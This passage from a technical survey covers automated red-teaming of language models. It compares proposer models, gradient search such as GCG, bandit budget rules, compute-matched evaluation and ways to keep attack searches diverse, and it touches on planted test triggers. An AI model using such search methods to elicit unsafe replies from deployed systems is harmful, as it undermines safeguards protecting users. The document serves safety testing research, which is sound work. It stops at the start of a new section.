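The better choice changes again if only new kinds of failure count. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) presents Good-UCB, a rule for searching several sources for items that none of them has produced before. Good-UCB replaces each source's success rate with a Good-Turing estimate, which counts only the items that have appeared exactly once in the whole search. Suppose 12 of the proposer's failures and one of the failures from token edits are each the only one of their kind found so far. The next proposal then has about a 12% chance of finding a new kind, and the next batch of edits about 1%. Per unit of budget, the rate is 0.12 for the proposer and 0.05 for the edits. The proposer is now the better choice, although the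 edits still find more failures for the same budget.

The bonus can delay this change for a long time. If the program adds UCB1's full bonus before dividing by cost, the edits still rank first. At these rates, it would make about 1,700 more batches of edits, using about 340 units, before trying the proposer again. Good-UCB has a parameter for the size of its bonus, and a tester would probably need to set it low when finds are rare and costs are unequal.

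A low bonus could make the program abandon an operator too early. *EPOCH* (2026), a method for designing heuristics with language models, guards against this by giving every operator a minimum probability of 5%. It rewards an operator mainly for the share of test problems where the operator's results beat the best so far. A minimum probability also makes sense in red-teaming, because an operator that has found nothing recently may be the only one that can reach some rare kind of failure.

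Credit is harder to assign in a hybrid because the operators depend on each other. A new proposal may score worse than the text it replaces but become the best prompt after 20 gradient rounds. If the program credits only the last operator that changed the text, gradient search gets all the credit and the program soon stops using the proposer. The program can avoid this by choosing between complete plans, such as "one proposal followed by 20 gradient rounds", and rewarding each plan for its final result.

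A bandit rule can also divide the budget between whole searches. Xing and colleagues ran ten searches side by side and used a bandit rule to decide which one got the next call to the language model. Over eight combinations of model and task, the mean score was 12.3% higher than with the best existing system for each combination. But this figure uses the best of three bandit rules for each combination. By the same calculation, giving the ten searches equal turns produced a gain of 5.6%, so a large part of the improvement did not depend on a bandit.

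### Comparing methods at equal cost

To find out whether a hybrid is worth its added complexity, a tester has to compare it with its parts using the same total amount of computation. Comparing them at equal numbers of steps is misleading because a step takes more computation in some methods than in others. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, one GCG round on Llama 3.1 8B takes about as much computation as generating 87 replies of 256 tokens. One round of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's reply, takes about as much as generating 26 replies.

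In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure the compute used by every part of a search in arithmetic operations. Processing L tokens with a model that has N parameters takes about 2NL operations. Their version of GCG tests 128 candidates per round, and they count its gradient calculation as three more runs of the model. The following operation counts use model sizes and token lengths typical of their experiments, and assume 1,000 tokens for the proposer.

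| Step | Calculation | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
| Write a proposal | 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 | 14 |
| Generate the target's reply | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge the reply | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| Run one gradient round | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |

Writing and testing one proposal takes 50 trillion operations, nearly two-thirds of them for judging. A gradient round with a reply and a judgement takes 246 trillion, about as much as five judged proposals. If the tester left judging out of the count, the ratio would appear to be about twelve to one. Gradient search doesn't need a judgement in every round, because it uses its own loss to guide the search.

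With a budget of 50,000 trillion operations, and a judgement after every tenth round of edits, a comparison could look like this:

| Method | What the budget pays for |
|---|---|
| Proposals alone | 1,000 judged proposals |
| Gradient search alone | About 234 rounds |
| Unguided edits | About 240 rounds with randomly chosen token replacements |
| Hybrid with an even split | 500 judged proposals and about 117 gradient rounds |

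The hybrid could use its 117 rounds to refine eleven proposals for ten rounds each, or two proposals for almost 60 each. The tester should choose between such plans using a separate set of goals, and put the same effort into tuning the other methods.

The comparison includes unguided edits because random token replacements matched GCG in an earlier test. A fifth method, the hybrid with random edits in place of gradient edits, would show whether the gradient still helps once a proposer has supplied the text. The two searches that only edit tokens should start from texts by the same proposer, and generating those texts should count toward their budgets. Otherwise, the hybrid might do better only because it had better starting points.

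The tester should compare results throughout the budget as well as at the end. *Streaming, Local, and Multi-Level (Hyper)Graph Decomposition* (2023) compares a memetic graph-partitioning algorithm to repeated runs of that algorithm's local component, giving each the same processors for an hour. The two performed equally well for the first 10% of the time, while the memetic algorithm built its initial population. It then moved ahead, so a test that ended during that first period would have missed its advantage.

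Ehghaghi and colleagues plot such curves for three methods. On one model without safety training, GCG and a method based on fixed templates both eventually succeeded on every test request, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation to succeed on half of them. Their searches ran for at most ten rounds, compared with 500 in the original GCG experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what gradient search can find with a large budget.

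Operation counts also leave out differences in running time, because a program can write many proposals in parallel, but each gradient round depends on the one before it. For a proposer such as GPT-4o, whose size is not public, the tester has to use price or running time instead. Training a proposer in advance also takes compute, which the tester should either include in the budget or report together with the number of searches needed to save that much compute.

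The tester should repeat every method with different random seeds and report the spread of results. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten seeds for each setting. Xing and colleagues criticise the common practice of reporting only the best of many runs, and note that FunSearch, a system for mathematical discovery, reached its target in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, a single run has about a 3% chance of success, while ten runs have about a 25% chance of at least one success.

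## Keeping the search from converging on one kind of failure

A hybrid can divide its budget well and still return many versions of the same failure. This can happen because the proposer mostly writes one kind of text or, even with a varied proposer, because selection keeps copying the candidates that score best. Several methods counter this by reserving places for candidates that differ from the top scorer. Most experiments with these methods used a proposer without gradient search, so their results apply only partly to hybrids.

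### How quickly the best candidate takes over

Binary tournament selection draws two candidates at random, copies the better one into the next generation, and repeats until the new generation is full. Suppose one of 64 candidates scores higher than the rest. The others are copied only when neither draw is the best candidate, so if they make up a share q of the population, their expected share of the next generation is q².

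| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by copies of the best candidate | 2% | 6% | 22% | 64% | 98% |

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, introduced the takeover time, the number of generations until copies of a single best candidate fill the population. After t generations of binary tournaments, the others' share is (1 − 1/n) raised to the power 2ᵗ. This falls to a single candidate when 2ᵗ is about n ln n, which gives

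t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln 2.

For 64 candidates, the takeover time is about 8 generations. A larger population helps little, since 640 candidates need only 12. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* explains that larger tournaments increase the selection pressure. With four competitors instead of two, ln 4 replaces ln 2, and the takeover time for 64 candidates falls to about 4 generations. Roulette-wheel selection, which picks parents in proportion to their scores, is gentler. According to *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), its takeover time typically grows as n log n, compared with log n for tournaments. Many prompt searches select more harshly than either. If a program keeps the best quarter of 64 candidates and makes four copies of each, the leader fills the population in three generations.

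The size of the lead makes no difference in a tournament. A prompt that scores 0.81 always beats one that scores 0.80, so a kind of failure can disappear from the search because its prompts scored very slightly lower than others.

The formula leaves out new candidates, but a varied proposer only slows the takeover. Suppose the proposer rewrites every selected text, and one in five rewrites of the leading kind switches to another kind that scores lower. The population settles into a cycle in which rewriting raises the other kinds' share from about 6% to 25%, and the next round of tournaments cuts it back to 6%. In a hybrid, a new proposal is at a further disadvantage because it competes with texts that gradient search has already improved.

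### Losing kinds by chance

A population also narrows when all its members have the same score, because the program then copies members at random and some leave no copies. This is called random drift or selection noise (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025, *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*).

Drift is much stronger in small populations. If a quarter of the members represent one kind of failure, the chance of losing that kind in a single generation of random copying is 0.75⁸, or 10%, in a population of eight, the size EPO uses. In a population of 64, it is about one in 100 million. The chance that two randomly picked members come from different original candidates is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the population size, so it halves about every 5 generations with eight members and every 44 with 64.

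Searches guided by a judge model are especially prone to drift because judges tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. Many successful prompts therefore tie, and which ones survive is random.

### Recognising a collapse

Near-duplicate texts are the most obvious sign of diversity collapse, but a collapsed population can also consist of texts that look different and share one topic or tactic. The best score may keep rising during the collapse, so a tester who plots only that score will not notice it. It is more useful to also plot the number of kinds of failure found so far, which stops rising when the search has collapsed.

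A plain count of kinds can still hide how unevenly the finds are spread. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, therefore report the effective number of topics,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of prompts on topic i. If 100 prompts cover ten topics equally, N is 10. If 91 of them are on one topic and the other nine topics have one prompt each, N is only 1.6.

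Recording which starting text each prompt descends from also helps. If the best prompts all descend from the same one of 50 starting texts, selection has discarded the descendants of the other 49, even if the current prompts vary in wording.

### Separate groups

Cardoso and colleagues divide ADAPT's ten prompts into three groups to prevent the convergence they see in EPO, where all prompts compete with one another. Each group keeps its two best prompts so far, and candidates from all groups compete for the other four places. The program ranks these candidates by how much they improve on their own group's previous best. If group A's best activation rises from 9.0 to 9.2 and group B's rises from 3 to 4, group B's candidate has priority despite its lower activation. No group can take more than twice its equal share of the four places.

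The drawback is that six of the ten places are tied to particular groups, even if two of the groups never find anything useful. Groups can also converge on the same pattern independently, since the program never compares their contents. ADAPT has an option to merge the groups late in the search, which frees the reserved places but restarts the competition that the groups were meant to prevent. How much the groups contribute to ADAPT's results is unknown. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) gives more general support for using groups, describing how competition within small neighbourhoods weakens selection over the whole population and lengthens the takeover time.

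### Species with limited room

Shelar and Desell's method, ToxSearch-S, forms groups during the search instead of fixing them at the start. It sorts prompts into species, each led by its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it enters a reserve pool of up to 500 prompts, where it may later start a new species. A species can have at most 25 members, so a successful one cannot fill the population. The program merges species whose leaders are close together and stops choosing parents from a species that has made no progress for seven generations.

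Distance here combines the texts with their effects:

d = 0.7 × (1 − cos) / 2 + 0.3 × d_reply,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two prompts' embeddings (one for each whole text) and d_reply is the difference between the toxicity profiles of the target's replies. If two prompts get replies with identical profiles, they can share a species at a cosine similarity as low as 0.29. A species can therefore contain quite different texts, and its limit of 25 places applies to all of them together.

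In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B served as both proposer and target, and Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1. Over five runs of 50 generations each, the peak score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The search with species also covered more topics.

*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) did not find this large gain. With about 1,000 evaluations per run and seven runs per method, peak scores were similar with and without species. The earlier experiment matched the number of generations rather than evaluations, which may explain part of its gap. The newer study also split the work between several processes. Using four made the search 3.2 times as fast without a reliable change in the peak score, so this is a practical way to do longer runs.

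Dividing the population into species leaves fewer evaluations for each one. The first experiment averaged 21 species per run, so a program that spread 1,000 evaluations evenly would give each species about 48.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) then examined how the definition of a species affects the search. They measured similarity either with embeddings or with a language model that judges whether two prompts imply each other. They formed species either around leaders, as before, or by linking each prompt to its close neighbours. With linking, if prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up in one species even if A and C have little in common.

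Each combination had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. Linking with the implication measure produced a few large species that mixed topics, and most of its high-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting topics. Linking with embeddings kept the species spread across more topics. This difference was not visible in the scores, because the implication-based version matched the highest median score in the experiment. The variety of meaning among the best prompts fell during the search in every configuration. Species may slow this decline, but there is no evidence in these experiments that they stop it.

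### Archives with one place per kind

MAP-Elites, the method behind the robot searches in the previous section, makes candidates compete only with others of the same kind. A designer chooses two or more axes, such as topic and tactic, and divides them into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found for it, and a new candidate can replace only the one in its own cell. Suppose a search finds three insults that score 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and a privacy leak that scores 0.3. A search that kept the three highest scores would lose the leak, but a grid with a cell for each topic would keep both the leak and the best insult.

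The archive needs a reliable label for every candidate, which often means another call to a judge model. Each added axis also multiplies the number of cells. Ten topics, ten tactics and ten languages give 1,000 cells, so a search with 1,000 evaluations could try each cell only once.

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran MAP-Elites on three commercial models and one open model. The grid's 216 cells combined six tactics, six text encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 cells, and coverage stopped growing after about 20 generations. That plateau is weak evidence that the search had exhausted the models' weaknesses. The program assembled each prompt from a tactic and an encoding, so both labels were set before the target replied, and any prompt could fill an empty cell, even one that the target refused. Coverage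 therefore measured which prompts the program could build. The scores were also crude, because the judge looked for refusal phrases and misclassified an estimated 12% of replies.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains several proposers using a grid whose axes are the risk category of the reply and the attack style of the prompt. Each proposer specialises in some of the styles, and the training instruction names the target cell. The reward is the product of three judged probabilities: that the reply belongs to the intended category, that the prompt has the intended style, and that the reply is unsafe. A prompt with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets a reward of 0.16 because its style probability is low, while one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 gets 0.45.

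The main comparison was with GFlowNets, a training method that aims to sample many good prompts instead of only the best. The researchers also tested a proposer they had fine-tuned to write for a named cell but had not trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Target model | GFlowNets | Fine-tuning with named cells | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 75% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 83% | 99% |
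| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 82% | 97% |

The figures are the share of cells filled. Fine-tuning with named cells did about as well as GFlowNets, so much of the coverage may come from telling the proposer what to write. The full method had an advantage because it was evaluated on the same grid it had learned to fill. It also had higher total toxicity over the archive, but its average toxicity per filled cell was within about 9% of that for GFlowNets, higher on one model and lower on two. The higher total therefore came mostly from filling more cells rather than from making the replies in each cell more harmful.

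Keeping only one prompt per cell discards a lot of potentially useful material. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt in a cell if its judged probability of an unsafe reply exceeds 0.6, after filtering out new prompts with too much word overlap. On one target model, it collected 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that keeps one prompt per cell. Both methods had a diversity score of 0.84, but Dang and colleagues computed the RainbowPlus score using only the best prompt in each cell. The score therefore shows that the cells still differed from one another, but not whether the roughly 100 prompts within each cell did.

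### Making novelty part of the score

A search can also reward novelty directly, without sorting its candidates into groups. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a proposer in two stages, the first for exploration and the second for intensification. In the first stage, the reward depends only on how much a prompt differs in wording and meaning from others in the same batch. The second stage also rewards toxicity in the target's replies and penalizes the proposer for moving away from its first-stage output, with the penalty weakening as training continues.

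| Method | Word overlap (Self-BLEU) | Share of distinct word pairs | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 0.403 | 0.650 | 0.467 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.610 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.946 | 0.651 |

GBRT optimises prompts with gradients, and CALM trains a proposer with a curiosity reward. ToxiPrompt did best on all three measures, but its first-stage reward included word overlap, so its low overlap is partly a result of training on that measure. Lee and Lee also ran five experiments that removed or changed parts of the method, but none trained a proposer for both goals at once with the same budget, so the benefit of separating the stages remains unproven. Training in separate stages also takes more compute than simpler single-stage methods.

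Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces*, leave the proposer unchanged and alter how it generates text. The program picks two parent prompts and lets the proposer write a new one using only tokens that appear in either parent. At each token, there is a small chance that the program lifts this restriction, which brings in new material. Selection is gentler than keeping the best, and the program ranks prompts by novelty as well as toxicity. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to

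1 / (κn + rank),

where n is the population size and the best candidate has rank 0. With n = 100 and κ = 0.01, the best candidate is ten times as likely to be chosen as the tenth best. With κ = 1, it is only 9% more likely.

On the model used to train the proposer, Neural Genetic Search reached an average toxicity of 0.71 and a diversity of 0.79, measured by embedding distance. Plain sampling from the same proposer reached 0.59 and 0.84. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, is simpler and gave a similar trade-off, with a toxicity of 0.79 and a diversity of 0.77. Beam search had the most extreme trade-off, with a toxicity of 0.99 and a diversity of 0.21.

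The method did better on models that the proposer had not trained against. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, toxicity was 0.59, compared with 0.25 for plain sampling and 0.40 for the lower temperature. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the population adapting during the search. Plain sampling gets no feedback from the new target, so the comparison is clearer evidence for using feedback than for this particular way of combining parents.

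### Protecting variety in a hybrid

Of the methods compared here, only ADAPT, EPO and the baseline GBRT follow gradients. ToxSearch-S, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, RainbowPlus, Mitra's search, ToxiPrompt and Neural Genetic Search learn about the target only from its replies, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when gradient search edits a prompt after the program has assigned it to a species or cell.

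Gradient search can change a prompt's category, for example by turning a question about medicine into one about football, so the program should relabel the edited prompt before deciding which prompt it competes with. Garbled prompts are harder to categorize because embedding models and judges may not interpret them consistently. It is probably safer to group them by the prompts they were derived from or by the target model's replies than by their own text.

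Each protected place also takes more compute when the search includes gradient rounds. In the earlier budget example, a hybrid with an even split has room for about 117 gradient rounds. With 20 species, each would get fewer than six, which is probably too few to improve most prompts much. A small number of groups, as in ADAPT, suits the gradient stage better. The program can still keep a larger archive of proposals and refine only a few from different cells.

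### Testing the diversity measures

Each of these methods depends on a measure of difference, and common measures can score rewording as variety. For example, "When must readers leave the building?" is a rewording of "What time does the library close?" but shares only one word with it, while "What time does the bank close?" shares five out of six. A measure of word overlap therefore rates the rewording as more novel than the question about a different place. Word-based measures can also rank methods differently. In the ToxiPrompt results, CALM is more varied than GBRT by word overlap but less varied by distinct word pairs.

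Embeddings handle synonyms better, but rewording a text still changes its embedding slightly, so a search that maximises distance can raise its score by rewording prompts. Embeddings also depend strongly on topic. Suppose a test model has a planted trigger that causes wrong answers whenever a prompt begins with a date. Ten such prompts on different subjects, such as cooking and football, would lie far apart in embedding space, although they all expose the same failure.

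Shelar and Desell's distributed study applied two embedding-based measures to the 50 most toxic prompts of each run, and the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders. RainbowPlus had the larger average distance between prompts, while ToxSearch-S had more clusters. A cluster needed at least three prompts close together, roughly within a distance of 0.25. Three invented sets of 50 prompts show how both measures can be misleading.

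| Set of prompts | Kinds | Average distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different, 0.6 apart | 50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ten groups of five, 0.6 apart | 10 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Two groups of 25, 1.0 apart | 2 | 0.56 | 2 |

Prompts within a group are 0.1 apart. The average distance is nearly the same for a set with two kinds of prompt as for a set with fifty, and the cluster count is zero for the most varied set.

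An archive avoids these problems only along the axes its designer chose. With topic and tactic as axes, the date trigger could fill a cell for every topic, so one failure would look like many. The program would discard a second trigger that worked with the same topic and tactic if it scored even slightly lower than the one already in the cell. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that setting the axes by hand limits how well their method adapts to new kinds of harm. Species do not need axes, but the choice of distance measure has a similar effect, as the mixed-topic species showed.

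Before relying on a measure, a tester can check it by planting several unrelated triggers in a test model. The measure should rise when a search recovers a second trigger and stay nearly flat when the search only rewords prompts for the first. Shelar and Desell's November study also checked the species against each prompt's ancestry and a separate embedding model, neither of which had guided the search.

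## Finding failures the proposer would not suggest

An archive can have a place for every kind of failure and still leave many places empty, because a search can only keep candidates it produces. Most hybrids get their starting texts from a language model, so the failures they find tend to reflect what that model usually writes. This inherited bias can skew the findings or leave gaps in them. More tries help slowly with inputs the proposer rarely writes, and not at all with inputs it never writes.

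### Where the bias comes from

Training data determine which texts a proposer is likely to produce. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one story cliché, involving a lighthouse and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in the data used to fine-tune an open model. A few thousand documents were enough to create a noticeable pattern in the model's output. A topic missing from the data presumably leaves an equally lasting gap, but people don't notice it because the texts never appear.

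Developers usually go on to train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this preference training makes a model's answers more alike because people favour familiar text. Their evidence includes 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find a response more helpful if a base model (one without preference training) gave it a higher probability.

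In the paper's model of this bias, a response y earns the reward

r(y) = u(y) + α log p₀(y),

where u is its real usefulness, p₀ is the base model's probability of writing it, and α measures how strongly raters favour typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Preference training usually also penalises a model for moving away from the base model, with some weight β. Under both pressures, the ideal model writes y with a probability proportional to

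p₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Because γ is greater than 1, it shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones, even when all are equally useful. If the base model gives three equally useful answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a γ of 3 changes them to 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The estimates of α are better evidence of the direction of this effect than of its size, because they come from log probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response.

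Other work also places the loss of variety at this stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Liu's finding that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, reduced it. After alignment, the answers to 40% to 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, all meant the same thing for a given question. Many of those questions have one right answer, so some of this agreement is desirable. Fine-tuning also does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset. A tester therefore has to measure a proposer's variety instead of assuming it is low.

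Refusals also skew a proposer's test prompts away from the topics it refuses most often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The competitors wanted help with defence, not test prompts, so a proposer's refusal rates could be very different. Some developers can avoid the problem by using a proposer they have not trained to refuse. Wallace and colleagues did this in some experiments, with an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker. Other testers should at least log refusals by topic, because a program that silently retries will hide them.

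The wording of the instructions also matters. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* presents an attacker that its developers neither trained nor tested for languages other than English. It still writes some attacks in other languages because switching language is one of the strategies used to start its training. It would probably use a strategy outside that set much less often.

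Examples can limit a proposer in a similar way. In feature-activation tests by Graham and colleagues, the dataset examples shown to GPT-4o activated the feature more strongly than its own attempts did for 81% of features, counting only acceptably fluent texts. GPT-4o could apparently imitate the examples but seldom improve on them. A hybrid that shows its proposer only the failures it has already found may therefore keep finding similar ones.

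### How alike the outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

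These numbers look less dramatic against a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar responses to the same request are when they use different ideas, such as when one compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief.

| Responses compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| To different requests | Median of about 0.11 |
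| To the same request, with different ideas | Median of 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same request, by different models | Averages of 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same request, by one model | Average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Much of the similarity between models therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the within-model repetition on 15 other models, where the average similarity was 0.805.

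Counting ideas is more informative than comparing embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, although the responses came from 15 models from three companies, and in 90.2% of the responses by 43 models in the original study's data. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect human writing. There is no human baseline to settle this, because Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that language models had written most of the small sample of responses they collected from crowdworkers.

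Rare answers matter more to a red-teamer than the source of the common one. The 750 responses contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors. This suggests asking a proposer for several different tests at once. *Verbalized Sampling* extends this idea by asking for several responses together with their probabilities, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Because it is meant to restore what the model learned before preference training, it helps little with gaps in the training data.

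Rewording the request may add less variety in ideas than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, including one that told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, one model's responses varied in about 29 independent directions of the embedding space, up from 17, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many responses as before, so it may have missed some new ideas.

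### A misleading description

A proposer can also make mistakes because the tester gave it wrong information. The misleading description that led GPT-4o to overlook a feature's response to the number "1" came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of automatically generated descriptions of internal features.

Graham and colleagues found the real pattern with both plain EPO and EPO-Assist. EPO-Assist also uses GPT-4o but gives it no description, so the description is a more likely cause of the failure than any inability of GPT-4o to write a suitable text.

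In a milder case, the dataset examples suggested that a feature responds mainly to recent celebrities. The EPO-based searches found text that got higher activations by mentioning famous people from the past. Graham and colleagues chose both features as illustrations, so these cases show that such errors occur but not how often.

In red-teaming, the description might be a list of expected risks or a theory about why a model fails. It is useful when correct, so the tester need not discard it altogether, but some proposals should come from a proposer that is given only candidates and their scores. If those proposals succeed where the ones based on the description fail, the tester has reason to doubt the description.

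### Operators learned from an archive

Engineers found a similar limit when they trained operators on the solutions a search had already saved. Gaier and colleagues compare such an operator to a face generator that was trained only on white faces and will never produce a black face.

Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021) tested this limit on two-dimensional shapes in *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*. Sixteen numbers define each shape by placing eight points on its outline. The researchers trained a network on example shapes to compress a shape into fewer numbers and rebuild it. They then ran the same search for varied, symmetrical shapes twice, once by changing the original numbers and once by changing the compressed ones. Changing the original numbers produced more variety. The network was better at blending shapes it had seen than at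 producing unfamiliar ones, so the researchers recommend using it mainly to judge how similar two shapes are.

A language model has learned from far more material than this network, so its range is much wider. The comparison fits best when a tester fine-tunes a proposer on earlier finds or shows it only those finds. In that case, Hagg and colleagues' advice to sort the finds with a learned model, but take some candidates from a source that has not learned from them, also seems sensible.

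The archive is still a good place to start the search. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that most quality-diversity searches make new candidates by altering saved ones, because ignoring them would amount to random search. Random alterations can lead out of the region the archive covers, but a learned operator tends to pull candidates back into it.

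Rewarding a proposer for success can narrow the range of its proposals further. In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while training against many defenders encouraged attacks on each one's specific weaknesses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks formed large, dense clusters when only the attacker learned, and were more spread out when the defender learned too. Both findings suggest that a proposer trained against one fixed target needs to be combined with other sources of attacks.

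### When gradient steps leave the proposer's range

Gradient search follows the target model's gradients, so it can move away from what the proposer tends to write. But in a hybrid it starts from the proposer's text and changes one token at a time, so it reaches a different kind of input only if the search accepts every edit along the way. The feature that responds to "1" is easy to trigger because one edit can insert the number, but a three-token password is hard to find because the first correct token brings no reward.

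Gradient search can also produce inputs with content that was not in the examples that created a behaviour. For the model that reacts to news headlines from July 2023, Graham and colleagues found that some of EPO's headlines mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant absent from the model's fine-tuning data.

A strong fluency penalty makes such escapes less likely. Like typicality bias, it favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, so it should pull the search back towards text like the proposer's. A tester who wants to find failures the proposer misses should run part of the search with little or no penalty and judge readability afterwards. Gradient search would still tend to miss useful changes to punctuation and formatting tokens, so some random edits are worth keeping too.

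To tell whether gradient search has found a failure the proposer would not suggest or has only refined a proposal, a tester has to look at kinds of input instead of exact strings. A twelve-token text with a cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token, which is average for ordinary writing, has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹. If testers judged by the probability of the exact string, almost any text, even an ordinary one, would count as something the proposer would never write.

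A better test is to label the refined input by kind and ask the proposer for 3,000 more texts under the original instructions. If none is of that kind, the tester can be 95% confident that the proposer writes that kind less than once in 1,000 tries. If 30 are, gradient search has improved an input of a kind the proposer already writes about 1% of the time. That can still be valuable, but it doesn't extend the search to kinds of input the proposer would miss.

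### Adding another source

Suppose a proposer writes a certain failure once in 100,000 tries. The chance that it misses the failure in 20,000 independent tries is

(1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Now give 20% of the tries to another source that writes the failure once in 1,000. The proposer has 16,000 tries left and the other source gets 4,000, so the chance that both miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85 × 0.018 ≈ 0.016.

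The benefit depends entirely on the other source's rate for this particular failure.

| Proposer's rate | Other source's rate | Missed by proposer alone | Missed by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 | Never | 0.018 | 0.041 |

If both sources share the gap, as in the two middle rows, mixing them doesn't help. In the last row, where only the proposer can write the failure, giving a fifth of its tries to the other source roughly doubles the chance of missing the failure, but that chance remains small. Mixing is therefore a good choice when a tester doesn't know where the gaps are.

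The result also changes if the sources need different amounts of computation per try. If each try from the other source takes ten times as much, as a gradient search might, 20% of the budget allows only 400 tries. The chance of missing the failure in the first row then rises from 0.016 to 0.57.

Averaging a source's possible rates can make a mixture look safer than it is. The chance of missing the failure is 0.82 if the other source shares the gap and 0.016 if it doesn't, so if both cases are equally likely, the overall chance is about 0.42. A tester who instead averaged the source's two rates before applying the formula would be assuming that the source is moderately useful, when it may be useless, and would get 0.11.

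Using two language models as proposers may add less variety than their different names suggest, because models from different developers can share habits. The river metaphor, for example, dominated across companies. Schaeffer and colleagues found more variety in responses pooled from 15 models than in one model's responses, with about 44 independent directions instead of 17. But the pool contained 750 responses and each model's set only 50, which accounts for some of the difference. Sources that work in different ways are more promising, such as gradient search from random tokens, passages of ordinary text, or people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that their trained attacker did not produce, even though it found more working attacks overall.

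### Checking for shared gaps

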